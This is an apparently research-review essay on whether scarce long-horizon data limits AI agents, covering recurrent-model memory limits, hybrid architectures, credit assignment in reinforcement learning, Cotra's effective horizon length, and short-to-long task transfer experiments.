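An ordinary LSTM could have learned longer timescales, but recurrent networks get very little training signal from distant events. The signal is the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. If a unit's gate stays at 0.9, an input from 100 steps back has only about 0.003% of its original influence on the current prediction, and the gradient through that unit shrinks by the same factor. This is the vanishing gradient problem. A network that starts with a short memory therefore gets little training signal from the errors that a longer memory would correct.

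Li, E and colleagues (2020), in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed a simple case in which all the units are linear. The correct output depends on the input from *t* steps ago with strength ρ(t), and the network has to match ρ(t) with a sum of exponentials, Σ a_i e^(−w_i t). Here w_i is the decay rate of unit *i*, or one divided by its timescale. The gradient for the decay rate of unit *k* is

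2a_k ∫ (−t) e^(−w_k t) [Σ a_i e^(−w_i t) − ρ(t)] dt.

The square brackets contain the network's error at lag *t*, and the factor t × e^(−w_k t) determines how much that error counts. For a unit with a timescale of 10 steps, an error at lag 200 counts about nine million times less than an equal error at lag 10. For a unit with a timescale of 200 steps, errors at lag 200 count the most. This may partly explain why building in long timescales helped the LSTM.

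When the network has matched the short-range part of ρ(t) but not another part at a long delay D, the loss is still large and the gradient is almost zero, so training stalls on a plateau. Li and colleagues proved that, for long delays, the time to leave the plateau grows at least as fast as e^(cD)/D², where *c* is a constant. Their proof covers only linear units with random noise as input, but they saw similar plateaus in experiments with nonlinear networks and a more advanced training algorithm.

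They also found that a slowly fading memory can require a very large network. If ρ(t) falls as t^(−(1+ω)), a number of units proportional to ω × ε^(−1/ω) is enough to keep the error below ε. Ignoring constants, for an error of 0.1 that is 10 units when ω is 1, 50 when it is 0.5, and 2,500 when it is 0.25.

They call the two effects together the "curse of memory". The result about network size is weaker than the one about training time, because it gives a number of units that would be enough but does not show that fewer would fail. Earlier results for particular values of ω suggest that far fewer may be enough, with the number growing only as the logarithm of the required accuracy.

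Neither effect depends on long-range patterns being rare. The analysis assumes unlimited data, and the output depends on the distant input in every example. A recurrent network can therefore have great difficulty learning a long-range pattern even when it appears throughout the training data. This makes poor long-range performance weaker evidence that long-range data is scarce, at least for recurrent networks.

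### A fixed state and a growing past

State-space models such as Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer recurrent models with a linear update, which lets a computer process a whole training sequence in parallel. They have much larger states than older recurrent networks, and how much of the state they keep depends on the token they have just read. The state still has a fixed size, and Chen and colleagues proved that this limits how much of the past a model can use.

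When a recurrent model is halfway through a text, everything it knows about the first half, apart from the current token, is in its state. If the state can hold only 1,000 bits, it can't provide more than 1,000 bits of information about the second half. In general,

shared information captured ≤ C × state size + log M,

where C depends on how many bits each number in the state can hold, and M is the size of the vocabulary.

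In natural text, the information that the two halves of a passage share, called bipartite mutual information, grows as a power of the passage's length. With an exponent of 0.6, a passage ten times as long has about four times as much. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can capture all of this information only if its state grows at least as fast, a requirement they call the L²M (long-context language modeling) condition. Transformers meet it automatically because they store something for every token. A recurrent model of fixed size must eventually fall short as texts get longer, however much data it trains on and however many long-range patterns the data contain. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee good predictions, because a model can store earlier text and still use it badly.

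They tested the idea by training GPT-2-style transformers and two state-space models, Mamba and Mamba-2, on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. The first test used artificial sequences in which the shared information grows as it does in language. The transformers' predictions were about equally accurate at every length. The smaller state-space models got worse as sequences got longer, and only much larger ones performed comparably at 4,096 tokens.

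On old books, a transformer with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million did about equally well near the start of a sequence, but the transformer did better later on. A transformer with 355 million parameters started out behind a Mamba model with 790 million but caught up by the end. Both kinds of model were trained on the same books, so a difference in data can't explain the result. Chen and colleagues add that the larger Mamba models may still be the more efficient choice for long texts, because the computation they need grows only in proportion to length.

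The theorem does not give the length at which a particular model's state will fill up, and that length could be very large. One recurrent layer in *Olmo Hybrid* has a state of about 550,000 16-bit numbers, or 8.8 million bits. Identifying a token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most 17 bits, so the layer has enough bits to record about 500,000 tokens exactly. Networks can't use their state nearly that efficiently. The layer's state consists of 30 tables of associations, each of which can hold at most 96 entries before they start to interfere with one another.

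An agent may also need only a small part of the shared information. A goal stated in 100 tokens takes at most 1,700 bits, which would fit easily in such a state if the model had learned to preserve it. The L²M condition therefore limits how well a fixed-size model can predict ever longer text, but not how long an agent can keep one goal.

### States that training never reached

Current recurrent models often fail at lengths where capacity is unlikely to be the main problem. Merrill and colleagues tested Falcon Mamba, a seven-billion-parameter state-space model, on RULER, a set of long-input tests. It scored 68.2 with inputs of 4,000 tokens, 23.8 at 16,000 and 0.0 at 64,000. The score of Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size trained on about as many tokens, fell from 94.9 to 67.8 over the same range.

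Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied a more basic failure. The official Mamba-2 models, which were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, become much worse at predicting ordinary text beyond that length. A model that forgot everything older than 2,048 tokens would not have this problem, because it would never work from more text than it did in training. Processing the earlier text must somehow interfere with the model's use of recent text.

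According to the "unexplored states hypothesis", the model fails on later states because it never encountered them in training. Every training sequence starts from a state of all zeros and ends after 2,048 tokens, so the model learns to predict only from the states that arise in between. Under this hypothesis, a model that trains for long enough overfits to those early states. In the smallest Mamba-2 model, the spread of the values in the state nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192.

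Two further findings support this explanation. Models trained on longer sequences performed better on long texts, as one would expect if they had visited more states. Training on more data of the same length, however, made the problem worse. A small Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens began to fail on longer ones only after training on more than 7.5 times the data that a common rule recommends for its size.

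The failing models were also too sensitive to the distant past. When the researchers removed the first tokens of a text, these models' next-token predictions changed a great deal, even thousands of tokens later.

If unfamiliar states are the problem, training from more varied starting states should fix it. The researchers gave three sizes of Mamba-2 another 100 steps of training, about 0.02% of the original amount, and compared four ways to set the initial state:

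| Initial state | Result on longer text |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement in the smallest model, no fix for the other two |
| Noise with the average and spread of real final states | Large improvement in the two smaller models, no fix for the largest |
| The final state from a different, unrelated sequence (State Passing) | All three models stable to 32,000 tokens |
| The final state from the previous part of the same text | All three models stable to 32,000 tokens |

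With 500 training steps, State Passing extended this stability to 128,000 tokens. It worked about as well as carrying the state over from the previous part of the same text, even though the starting state came from an unrelated text and contained no useful information about the new one. The training sequences were no longer than before and contained no additional long-range dependencies. This failure came from a lack of training on the states that long texts produce.

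This result may have a parallel in agents. After a thousand steps, an agent's context may contain a half-finished project and a long list of failed attempts, unlike anything in short training records. If this unfamiliarity causes trouble, a developer could start short training episodes from the middle of long runs. But an agent's situation is much more complicated than a recurrent state, and the Mamba-2 experiments tested only text prediction and a few simple tasks.

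### Stable predictions and real memory

A model can be stable at 128,000 tokens even if its predictions depend only on the last 2,048. State Passing made the Mamba models less sensitive to distant tokens. This removed a harmful influence, but it does not show whether the models could use distant information when a task requires it.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore ran three tests that require distant information. In one, the model has to recall a five-digit number from somewhere in a long text. They trained models for this task on texts of 2,048 tokens, with the initial state set to noise that resembled real final states. The 780-million-parameter model then found the number every time in texts of 256,000 tokens, more than a hundred times longer than any it had trained on for the task.

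This result is strong evidence against the idea that a model can never bridge a span longer than those in its training data. But the task is easy, because a five-digit number is only about 17 bits and the model had been trained to keep exactly that kind of information. An agent usually can't predict which details will matter later.

BABILong is a harder test that hides the facts needed for simple reasoning problems in long texts. State Passing also clearly improved the same model's scores on this test, and the model's performance remained reasonable at up to 256,000 tokens.

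The gains were more limited when the model had to remember its whole input. The researchers trained small models to copy strings of 50 to 100 tokens, then tested them on strings of 300. State Passing raised the share of characters copied correctly from 27% to 47%.

### Hybrid models

Many developers now combine recurrent layers with attention layers. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) lists Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K3 as examples. The attention layers store every token, so the model's total state grows with the text and the L²M condition no longer rules out long contexts.

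The closest large-scale comparison with a transformer is between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3. The two models are similar in size and training, but three-quarters of Olmo Hybrid's layers are recurrent (Gated DeltaNet), where Olmo 3 has layers that can attend only to nearby text. Merrill and colleagues extended Olmo Hybrid to long inputs in two ways. One was YaRN, which Olmo 3 also uses. The other was Gelberg and colleagues' method of removing the distance labels from the attention layers. The table gives RULER scores.

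| Model and extension method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, no distance labels | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

The hybrid was slightly worse than Olmo 3 on short inputs and much better on long ones. This shows that recurrent layers can be more useful than layers with a limited attention window, but not that they are better than attention to the whole text, because Olmo 3 uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers.

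Most of the evidence suggests that the hybrid's better scores come from its attention layers, rather than from its recurrent layers carrying information over long distances. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off the attention in two hybrid families, RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and the models' success at retrieving facts fell to zero. Retrieval was nearly perfect when they kept only 15% of the attention heads, the separate units within attention layers.

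In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied small hybrids trained on texts of 16,000 tokens. Restricting the recurrent layers to roughly the last 2,048 tokens hardly changed predictions that depended on distant text, but restricting the attention layers in the same way made those predictions much worse. The recurrent layers could in principle have carried information from the very beginning of the text, but they seem to have held little useful information from so far back.

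Recurrent layers may still help with retrieval by preparing the queries that attention layers use to search the context. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrids a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the word paired with one of the items. In Qwen3.5, the recurrent layers just before a key attention layer prepared its query. When the researchers copied the output of those recurrent layers from a prompt about one item into a prompt about another, the model gave the answer for the item in the first prompt in 97 to 99% of cases. Removing the first recurrent layer reduced accuracy to 5% or less, even with all the attention layers intact. Because the lists were short, these results show how the layers divide the work of retrieval but not how long the recurrent state retains information.

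Hybrid models trained on the same data can also learn long-range retrieval at different speeds. Qiao and colleagues compared hybrids that combine full attention layers with either recurrent layers or layers that attend to a window of the last 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. After enough training, all the hybrids reached similar long-range performance, but those with the largest window improved most slowly. They argue that a wide window already provides most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so the full attention layers gain less from learning to look further back. If they are right, how much a model benefits from scarce long-range examples depends partly on how well its other layers can predict the next token without long-range retrieval.

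Hybrids with recurrent layers can still break down on texts longer than those they were trained on. *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) reports that a Gated DeltaNet hybrid failed once its input exceeded its training length. Liu and colleagues found that hybrids with recurrent layers did better than those with small attention windows on texts up to the training length, but worse on longer ones. To remedy this, they limited the recurrent layers to recent tokens and adjusted the attention layers to search longer texts. Without further training, a model trained on texts of 4,000 tokens could then find a planted fact every time in texts of 64,000 tokens, sixteen times its training length.

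Long outputs may pose a separate difficulty. After being trained to follow instructions, Olmo Hybrid did better than Olmo 3 on tests of knowledge but worse on several tests that require extended reasoning. Merrill and colleagues think training data better suited to the hybrid might help. They also found that its scores dropped sharply under some software settings, apparently because small numerical differences built up as the model repeatedly updated its state. Storing the state with 32 bits per number instead of 16 brought the scores back to a similar level, which suggests that rounding errors contributed to the drop.

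## What it costs to learn from long episodes

When a language model trains on a million tokens of text, it gets feedback on its prediction of each token. An agent that works through a million tokens in reinforcement learning may get only one score, at the end. Long episodes are scarce for a different reason than long documents. A developer can generate as many as the budget allows, but each one is expensive and gives little information about which actions were right.

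### One score for a thousand actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions to build an online shop, and the shop fails its final test because action 700 deleted a file. The agent gets a score of zero, with no indication that action 700 was the cause. Credit assignment is the problem of tracing a result back to the actions responsible for it.

A popular training method for language models, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), leaves this to averaging. The model attempts the same task several times, and every action in attempt *i*, which scored R_i, gets the same weight:

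A_i = (R_i − average score of the group) / (spread of the group's scores).

Training makes actions with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. After the failed attempt at the shop, the 999 sensible actions become less likely along with the bad one. With enough attempts this does no lasting harm, because sensible actions appear more often in successes than in failures.

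Longer episodes need more attempts, though. Suppose each decision raises or lowers the final score by one point, more or less at random, and we want to measure the effect of one decision. In an episode of ten decisions, the other nine together typically move the score by three points, and averaging about ten episodes reduces that noise to the size of one decision's effect. In an episode of 1,000 decisions, the others typically move the score by about 32 points, and getting the noise that low takes about 1,000 episodes.

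Real tasks can be worse, because one late mistake can turn a success into a failure. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Outcomes to Actions* that the resulting noise can grow exponentially with the length of the interaction. They also criticize GRPO for comparing every action with the group's average result from the start of the task, when the agent's chances may have changed completely by the halfway point. If the agent has just found the right web page, it will probably succeed even if its next few actions are useless, and those actions get credit they didn't earn. In their experiments with a search agent, this mismatch could become severe as they allowed more turns, and GRPO training sometimes collapsed abruptly.

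### What a fixed budget buys

Long episodes also use up a training budget quickly. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of an agent at once for 30 days and updates the model each time all the copies finish an episode.

| Length of episode | Scored episodes | Updates to the model |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 432,000,000 | 43,200 |
| One day | 300,000 | 30 |
| One month | 10,000 | 1 |

The month-long episodes produce 10,000 scores, all on the last day, so the developer can update the model only once and needs another month to find out whether the update helped. Training on just 239 long records clearly improved GLM-4.6, but that doesn't show 10,000 scores are enough, because each record contained every step of a good attempt for the model to imitate, while a score is a single number.

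The table counts the time an agent spends running. A simulation such as Vending-Bench can fit months of business into a few hours, but that doesn't help an agent that has to wait for real customers to come back.

Reusing old episodes would reduce the number of new ones needed for training. GRPO and similar methods are on-policy, meaning they learn from fresh attempts by the current model. *Q-learning is not yet scalable* explains that off-policy methods can learn from any record, however old, and can teach a robot dog to walk in 20 minutes of real-world practice. But the essay also argues that Q-learning, the most widely used off-policy method, does not yet scale.

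### Effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, built the cost of slow feedback into a forecast. She wanted to know how much computing it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), which she illustrated with a model that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. The "anchors" are biological quantities, such as the computing power of the human brain, that she used to guess how large such a model would be. For her main estimates she used the formula

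training computation = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model uses per second of experience, P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples it needs. H, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience in one example, defined as how much data the model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change has made it better or worse. Delayed results, rare rewards and a large element of chance all increase H.

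Cotra's example was a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed about three billion parameters, 10^11 calculations per second and an effective horizon of one hour. With her values for K and α (1,700 and 0.8), the model needs about 65 billion hour-long examples, which takes about 2 × 10^25 calculations and costs $200 million. If one second of play were enough to tell a better model from a worse one, the same formula would put the cost at about $60,000.

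For transformative AI, she considered three ranges of H.

| Range | Median effective horizon | Median training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10^31 calculations |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 calculations |
| Long | About one year | 10^38 calculations |

She called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She argued that H might be long because a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. GPT-3 was trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, but it was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Humans probably owe their efficiency to natural selection, which favored changes to the brain based on their effects over whole lifetimes. Training a model to learn that efficiently might therefore require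 examples lasting months or years.

She also gave reasons to expect a shorter horizon. Human supervisors can reward actions that usually pay off later, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. A long decision may break down into short steps of reasoning that a model can learn separately. And some long-range behaviour may be simple enough to learn from very few examples. For instance, an agent might need millions of short examples to learn to walk, and then only a handful of long ones to learn that the reward is always to the left.

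A realistic task mixes skills of many lengths, and their average length depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a share *q* of the training data goes to skills that take a second, the same share of the remainder goes to skills ten times as long, and so on up to about 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 80% and 4.4 years if *q* is 20%. A high *q* is reasonable only if short skills transfer well to longer ones, so the estimate depends on how well they transfer, which nobody could check in 2020.

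### A test with handwritten digits

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested one part of this idea. At each step, their agent saw a handwritten digit, named it, and immediately got a reward of one if it was right or zero if it was wrong. The next digit was random, so no action had any later consequences. The researchers artificially lengthened the task's horizon to *h* steps by giving each action credit for rewards over roughly the next *h* steps, including rewards it had not affected. They multiplied the weight of each later reward by γ = 1 − 2/(*h* + 1) for every step of delay, and varied *h* from 1 to 256.

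According to their theory, the noise in the training signal is approximately

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2).

Here Σ is the noise inherent in the task, and the other term comes from misplaced credit. That term is zero when *h* is 1 and grows almost in proportion to *h* when *h* is large. The number of steps needed to reach a given skill should therefore be roughly *a* + *b* × *h*, a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. The number of steps the models needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely overall, though less closely for short horizons and large models.

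The fixed amount matters most when the horizon is short. If a task needs a million training steps plus 10,000 for each unit of horizon, lengthening the horizon from 1 to 100 roughly doubles the training, from about one million steps to two million. Lengthening it from 10,000 to a million, also a hundredfold increase, multiplies the training by about 99.

Hilton and colleagues concluded that Cotra's computing requirement would eventually grow in proportion to horizon length, but only once the fixed amount had become negligible. They did not know whether that happens in any realistic task. If it doesn't, learning from long episodes takes less computing than her formula implies. But their experiment left out much of what makes long tasks hard. The agent got a useful reward at every step, so it never had to search for a rare success. Having to search for one could increase the computing required.

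They also found that a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 as on the digits with *h* = 1. A longer horizon could explain some of the difference, but Dota 2 is also a far more complicated task than naming digits.

### Is duration the right measure?

Gwern, who had argued that long tasks leave time to correct mistakes, also questioned the theoretical case that longer tasks must be harder. Many theoretical results concern regret, the total amount by which an agent falls short of the ideal strategy. Regret can only grow as an episode gets longer. But the ideal strategy may do much better with more time, so an agent can accumulate more regret and still get a better result. For example, a language model that writes out its reasoning takes many more steps than one that answers immediately, but it often solves more problems.

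The number of steps can also exaggerate how long a task really is. Gwern imagined playing noughts and crosses 1,000 times in a row and getting a single score at the end, and did not expect this to be much harder than one game. He is surely right about the skill involved, but the digit experiment suggests that learning it from the combined score would take more games, because that score mixes each game's result with 999 unrelated ones.

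In another of Gwern's examples, an AI chief executive might run a company for years by email, drawing on the enormous written record of business decisions, yet be unable to fetch a visitor a cup of coffee, because people have written very little about the physical details of doing so. If this is right, scarce data does limit what AI can do, but data can be scarce for short tasks too.

OpenAI Five is a less clear case. Gwern cited it as a system with a short training horizon and apparent foresight, but Cotra thought it won largely because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game.

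*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, published by the AI research group Epoch, reaches what it calls a weak conclusion against using horizon length to predict computing needs. A developer can do most of the training on short tasks and finish with a little on long ones, so applying the formula to the whole job would overestimate the computing needed for a task like running a company, whose horizon might seem up to 100 million times as long as that of balancing a pole on one's hand. The horizon is also hard to measure. In a reply to a reader, the author added that people learning to run a company probably get much of their useful feedback in far less than months or years.

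Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that the choice of horizon made little difference to Cotra's forecast because the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancelled out. Her largest error was expecting better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

The post also argues that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, so a short horizon can't be enough for human-level AI. This treats the length of a task as the effective horizon, but Cotra's H is how much experience it takes to judge a change during training. A model that learned mainly from single tokens can now do jobs that take people hours, which is better evidence for her point that short-horizon training can produce longer-horizon skills.

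### The missing record of long-term action

Cotra expected models to be best at whatever they practised most. A language model, for example, would make more mistakes in the logic of a long story than in its grammar. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, applies the same reasoning to agents. The post's guess is that training consists of perhaps 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Models get much less practice at long tasks such as founding a company, because no data centre can run them a billion times a day.

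People don't found a billion companies either, yet they manage with little practice, partly because they learn more from each example. They may also have inherited a basic grasp of how to pursue distant goals, since for hundreds of millions of years, animals that were better at finding mates and avoiding predators left more descendants. Models inherit nothing of this kind, so they have to reconstruct it from data. This works for grammar because text contains plenty of examples. There is no comparable record of long-term action, so models have to learn it from fragments from books, worked examples and short reward training.

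This is probably the best argument for the data-limit hypothesis, because it concerns conduct, where data are scarce. It is less clear how much humans inherited. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information for the whole body, including the brain, so it has no room for a detailed guide to how projects go wrong. Cotra took the genome's small size as a possible hint that there is relatively little to learn over periods of years, in which case a model might need only a few long examples.

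She also gave a reason to doubt this. If a model needed only about as many examples as the genome has bytes, training one to pick up new video games quickly would have cost little more than $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried to build models that learn complex new skills quickly, but none had succeeded.

### Whether reward training can supply the experience

Models could also gain the missing experience by attempting long tasks themselves. Supporters of this approach argue that it would teach skills nobody knows how to grade. A model that trains on proving short lemmas, the intermediate steps of a larger proof, may never learn which lemmas are worth proving. It would need that judgement to prove theorems that take months of exploration.

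The main objection is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that already occurs. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, every score equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing. In a minimal example from Gwern, an agent on a line gets a reward only after moving *n* steps in the right direction. If it chooses left or right at random, it will take ten correct steps in a row about once in a thousand attempts, and twenty about once in a million. Given a recording of an expert, it could probably solve the problem without any attempts of its own.

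Language models don't start from random behaviour, and even very weak ones occasionally succeed. Pythia-70M, with only 70 million parameters, begins to solve competition mathematics problems when it gets 10,000 attempts at each. But rare successes are much less useful when episodes are long. If an agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the budget in the earlier example yields 43,200 successes with one-minute episodes, 30 with day-long episodes and only one with month-long episodes.

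The usual remedy is a curriculum, in which the developer starts with short tasks and lengthens them as the model improves, so that success is never far out of reach. Sceptics have predicted that this will stop working beyond some length, because they argue that reward training only brings out abilities a model already has.

*Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?* (2026) provides some evidence against an early limit. When language models were trained on logic problems, the amount of training needed, T, grew as a power law, T ∝ D^γ, where D is the depth of reasoning required. The exponent γ was higher for more expressive kinds of logic, and a curriculum substantially reduced the growth in training. A power law grows much more slowly than the exponential in the example of the line. If γ were 2, doubling the depth would quadruple the training needed, whereas going from ten steps to twenty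 on the line makes success a thousand times rarer. But logic problems are unusually well suited to a curriculum, because a developer can set their depth exactly and check every answer.

### What developers have tried

METR has suggested that the length of tasks agents can do may have grown faster from 2024 partly because agents were trained on the results of multi-step tasks. The leading companies have published little about the episodes they train agents on, so most of the detailed evidence comes from academic work.

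In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce the results of research papers. A full attempt can take about 12 hours and doesn't fit in the model's context window. They first had the model imitate thousands of long records from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. To make these fit, they cut each record into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper at the start of every piece. Then they used reinforcement learning with time limits of two, then four, then six hours. A second model graded each attempt against a detailed list of criteria, so a partly successful attempt could still get a useful score.

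| Stage of training | Score on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.6 |
| Imitation of long records, in pieces | 55.9 |
| Reward training, two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Reward training, four-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Reward training, six-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation raised the score by 17 points and lengthened the average attempt from 115 turns to 733. Reward training added another seven points. Its largest gain came with the longest time limit, six hours, but the model had also had the most training by then, so it's unclear how much the extra time contributed. Test attempts already averaged almost nine hours before reward training began, so even the six-hour limit cut many practice attempts short. The model still improved at the full task.

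Reward training improved results on other tests only slightly. The model solved 314 of 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 304. It also solved 8 of 48 tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, up from 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A different approach is to give the agent more help during practice. Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, changed the training environment so that it sometimes suggested a next action. Later in training, it instead provided extra information, such as progress on the task. They trained two small Qwen3 models with three reward-training methods and tested them without this help. Average scores were 2.8 percentage points higher than after ordinary training. But some results got worse. One model's score fell from 41% to 34% on requests where the user had left out essential information, perhaps because the hints had taught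 it to act when it should have asked a question. The episodes in their pilot study lasted only 15 steps.

Jiang and colleagues worked on credit assignment directly. Their method represents the meaning of each action and its situation as a list of numbers, so that two differently worded versions of the same search get similar lists. It then gives more credit to actions that resemble those in successful attempts, even if they occurred in failed ones. On questions requiring a search engine, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 44.1, compared with 39.5 after GRPO. On TextCraft, a text game about making objects, its success rate rose from 87% to 93%. The extra calculations added less than 1% to training time.

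One version of the method compares the agent's actions with a fixed set of earlier successes, so the model can learn even when all its current attempts fail. This partly answers the objection that success is out of reach. But the researchers collected those successes by sampling from the model before reward training, so it had to succeed occasionally from the start. A developer using the method for month-long projects would first need some successful attempts at projects of that length.

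## Whether skill at short tasks carries over to long ones

A cyclist who can get from any street corner to the next can cross a city without ever having practised the whole route. If long tasks can likewise be done as a series of short ones, an agent can learn them from short episodes, and the scarcity of long ones matters much less. This is the most direct way the data-limit hypothesis could be wrong. Theory shows that short-task skill can carry over under certain conditions, but experiments with language models have had mixed results.

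### When short skills are enough

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that have to reach a given goal from a given starting state. Suppose the cyclist is at *s*, wants to reach *g*, and passes a waypoint *w* on the fastest route. The agent is "planning invariant" if it acts the same way whether its target is the goal or the waypoint:

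π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w),

where π(a | s, g) is the probability of taking action *a* in state *s* with goal *g*. The best action then depends only on the current state and the next subgoal.

Myers and colleagues proved that an agent can master long trips by mastering short ones, provided it sets off for a distant goal exactly as it would for a waypoint on the best route there. Suppose the agent always takes the best route to any goal less than ten minutes away, wherever it starts. A goal just under twenty minutes away has a waypoint about halfway, less than ten minutes from either end. The agent takes the best route to the waypoint, and from there the goal is also less than ten minutes away. It has therefore mastered twenty-minute trips, and the same argument extends to forty minutes, eighty minutes and so on. Myers and colleagues call this horizon generalization.

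An agent can get this property from the way it estimates distances. If d(s, g) is the estimated time from *s* to *g*, a detour through *w* should never seem quicker than the direct trip:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

Some neural networks have a structure that guarantees this. The distance can differ between the two directions, which is useful because deleting a file is quicker than recovering it.

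The proof assumes that the state includes everything that affects what happens next. For a cyclist, location may be enough, but a shop manager's state also includes promises to customers and each supplier's recent record. The proof also assumes that the agent is good at short trips everywhere, including in places that only long trips reach. A cyclist who has practised only in the city centre may get lost in the suburbs.

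Real agents also succeed less often each time the distance doubles. If an agent keeps a fraction η of its success rate at each doubling, it keeps η¹⁰ after ten doublings, when the distance is 1,024 times the original. In a simple navigation task, the best method had an η of about 0.8, which would leave 11% of the original success rate, while some simpler methods had about 0.5, which would leave 0.1%. Myers and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach goals up to 10 metres away. Some methods let it reach more distant goals, but none generalised perfectly.

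### Chains of school problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on long tasks, which they built by joining school maths problems so that each needs the previous answer. In one example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, which comes to $10. The next problem sets the price of a wallet at ten times that answer and asks how much more money a girl needs to buy it, which is $5. The last problem uses that 5 as the number of pages in a letter that a man writes to each of two friends twice a week, and asks how many pages he writes in a year, which is 1,040. The model got a reward only if the final answer was right.

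The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. For comparison, they used the same amount of computing to train on single problems only or on chains of five only. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Problems in the chain | Original model | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of five | Trained on one to five in stages |
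|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

Getting better at single problems hardly helped with chains. The original model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 68.5% of pairs, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that longer chains require additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Part of the gap might also come from the substituted numbers, which could make some later problems harder.

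Practice at one length helped with the next. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, before the model had trained on any chains of four. The fully trained model still failed almost every time on chains longer than five. But when the researchers gave each model 128 attempts, the trained model solved clearly more of the chains of six to eight than the original did. This is evidence against the sceptics' view that reward training only brings out abilities a model already has.

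Some of the skill carried over to unfamiliar problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, while ordinary training on single problems raised it to 6.9%. On logic puzzles it rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 12.4%. The model also did slightly better on LongBench v2, going from 35.0% to 37.9%, but slightly worse on geometry.

These results support the weak form of the hypothesis, because the model needed practice at or near each length. They also show that developers can make long examples out of short ones. When Motwani and colleagues used more short chains and fewer long ones, the model did about as well after more training computation. However, the prompt always listed the steps in order, so the model never had to decide what to do next.

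### A model that could do four steps but not sixteen

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer with workflows in which an agent sorts, filters and changes tables of data. At each step, the agent sees the tables produced so far and two recipes, one for the correct next step and one for another step in the same workflow. It has to pick the right recipe and write the command, and a tool does the calculation. The agent gets twice as many attempts as there are steps.

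The table shows how many of 20 workflows a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters completed.

| Training | What the model saw in the test | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All tables | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-step workflows | All tables | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Workflows of the same length as the test | All tables | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 4-step workflows | Only the tables needed next | – | 20 | 18 |

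The training sets for the three workflow lengths each contained 800 actions, so the model trained on 16-step workflows had only 50 complete examples, while the model trained on four-step workflows had 200. The 16-step model succeeded with fewer examples because they included the later stages.

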